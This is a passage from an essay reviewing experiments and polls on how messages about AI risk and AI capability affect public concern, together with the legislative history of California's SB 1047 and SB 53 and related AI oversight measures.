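The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. An effect of 0.28 is 7 per cent of the distance from the bottom of a five-point scale to the top. Of the seven estimates for immediate harm, only one is negative, the fall of 0.42 in May. It just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and it is what the distraction hypothesis predicts, so it deserves attention. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Before adjustment, the June P-value was 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.146 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of

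0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or about −0.18 to +0.40

This interval excludes a fall as large as the one in May, though not a small one.

After these experiments, it is hard to maintain that reading about extinction makes people care much less about bias or lost jobs. Richards and colleagues could reply that they were mainly worried about regulators, researchers and funders rather than the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms less visible. A parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose its subject even if every voter cares about both kinds of danger. In May, Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies, but their article doesn't report the result.

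Another experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested whether human-like descriptions of AI distort opinion. Participants read articles about language models or recommendation systems, and the researchers analysed 815 responses. One version of an article referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", while another mentioned only the mechanisms behind them. The wording made no substantial difference to participants' views on losing control of AI, on safety testing or on who is responsible for harm. Views did change in a separate group that read articles warning of catastrophe, so a single reading can shift opinion, but apparently not through human-like wording alone. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of exposure to such wording might still have an effect.

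Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to win support, even if they distract nobody. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

Experiments also support Marcus's claim that documenting the harms of limited systems helps the case for oversight. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people told about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more supportive of stricter oversight, and even of stopping AI development. Such deception, for example with a fake video, doesn't require a system that reasons or plans. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* similarly reports that workers became less supportive of government use of AI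 after learning about risks such as racial bias, and that the effect was still present days later.

### Whether hearing about limits lowers support for rules

None of these experiments tests Newton's claim. To test it, researchers would have to give some people accurate evidence of what language models can't do, give others none, and ask both groups which safeguards they support. No published experiment seems to have done this.

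UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarises the nearest evidence, a survey experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they told some of their 2,440 American participants that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the rest no date. Only the 2060 group became significantly more worried than the group without a date, perhaps because its forecast was more believable. On Newton's reasoning, the distant date should have reassured them. Shorter timelines did not generally increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

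This is weak evidence against the idea that people relax when a danger seems far off. But every participant who received a date read that the technology was coming, whereas the people Newton had in mind think it may never come. The policies in the experiment also dealt with unemployment, not catastrophe.

Survey evidence gives Newton some indirect support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses 2023 survey responses from 1,099 Americans. Those who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some advanced forms. If scepticism about capability makes AI seem less risky, it might reduce that support. But the survey can't show that perceived risk causes people to want restrictions. Distrust of technology companies, for example, may lead someone both to see more risk and to want a ban. Learning that a model is unreliable could also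 make it seem riskier, as it does to Marcus.

A better experiment would use three groups. One would read only about the models' failures, another would read the same account with examples of harm that limited systems have caused, and the third would read neither. If support for safeguards fell only in the first group, the comfort would come from leaving out the harms, and sceptics who mention them, as Marcus does, would avoid creating it. If support fell in both the first and second groups, Newton's criticism would apply to Marcus as well.

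Even then, the effect on public opinion might not matter much. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026) reported that, in a poll of 1,690 adults, 89 per cent wanted companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent review before release. In the same poll, 43 per cent thought that rules drafted by the industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9 per cent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. If a message reduced support for disclosure or review by five points, 84 per cent would still be in favour. Where governments have done less than the public wants, the reasons probably lie more with legislators and the people who lobby them than with public opinion.

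### The reasons lawmakers gave

The veto of California's SB 1047 is the best-known defeat for oversight of advanced AI in the United States. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. LeCun, who considered existential risk an illusion, opposed it. But Marcus supported it, and so did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, although they expect much more from the technology than he does.

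In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He did not say that models were too weak to be dangerous, and he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His reasons are closer to Marcus's view that harm depends on use and access than to the view that language models can do little.

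Newsom's veto message gives his public reasons, which may not be all of them. Large technology companies and investors had lobbied against the bill, and he also wrote that he feared it would harm innovation. Nobody can tell from the message how much each consideration influenced him, or whether doubts about capability made it easier for others to oppose the bill.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control. The legislature acted on the concern that advanced systems could develop these abilities, and didn't have to find that any model already had them. Testing rests on the same, more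 modest assumption. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

Any of several changes could explain why SB 53 became law in 2025 after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and outside audits, and it followed a report from experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after his veto. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, having offered only qualified support for SB 1047. Models had also improved in the meantime. The different outcomes therefore don't show that warnings about capability failed in 2024 and succeeded in 2025.

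The White House accord is a better test of the idea that belief in powerful AI leads to strong rules. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026), reports that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls and an external auditor for each company. The document is called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", so it doesn't dismiss what AI might do, but it is voluntary. This counts against assuming that officials who take extraordinary capability seriously will also make safeguards compulsory. It doesn't show that talk of superintelligence weakened the result, because Trump opposed binding rules anyway.
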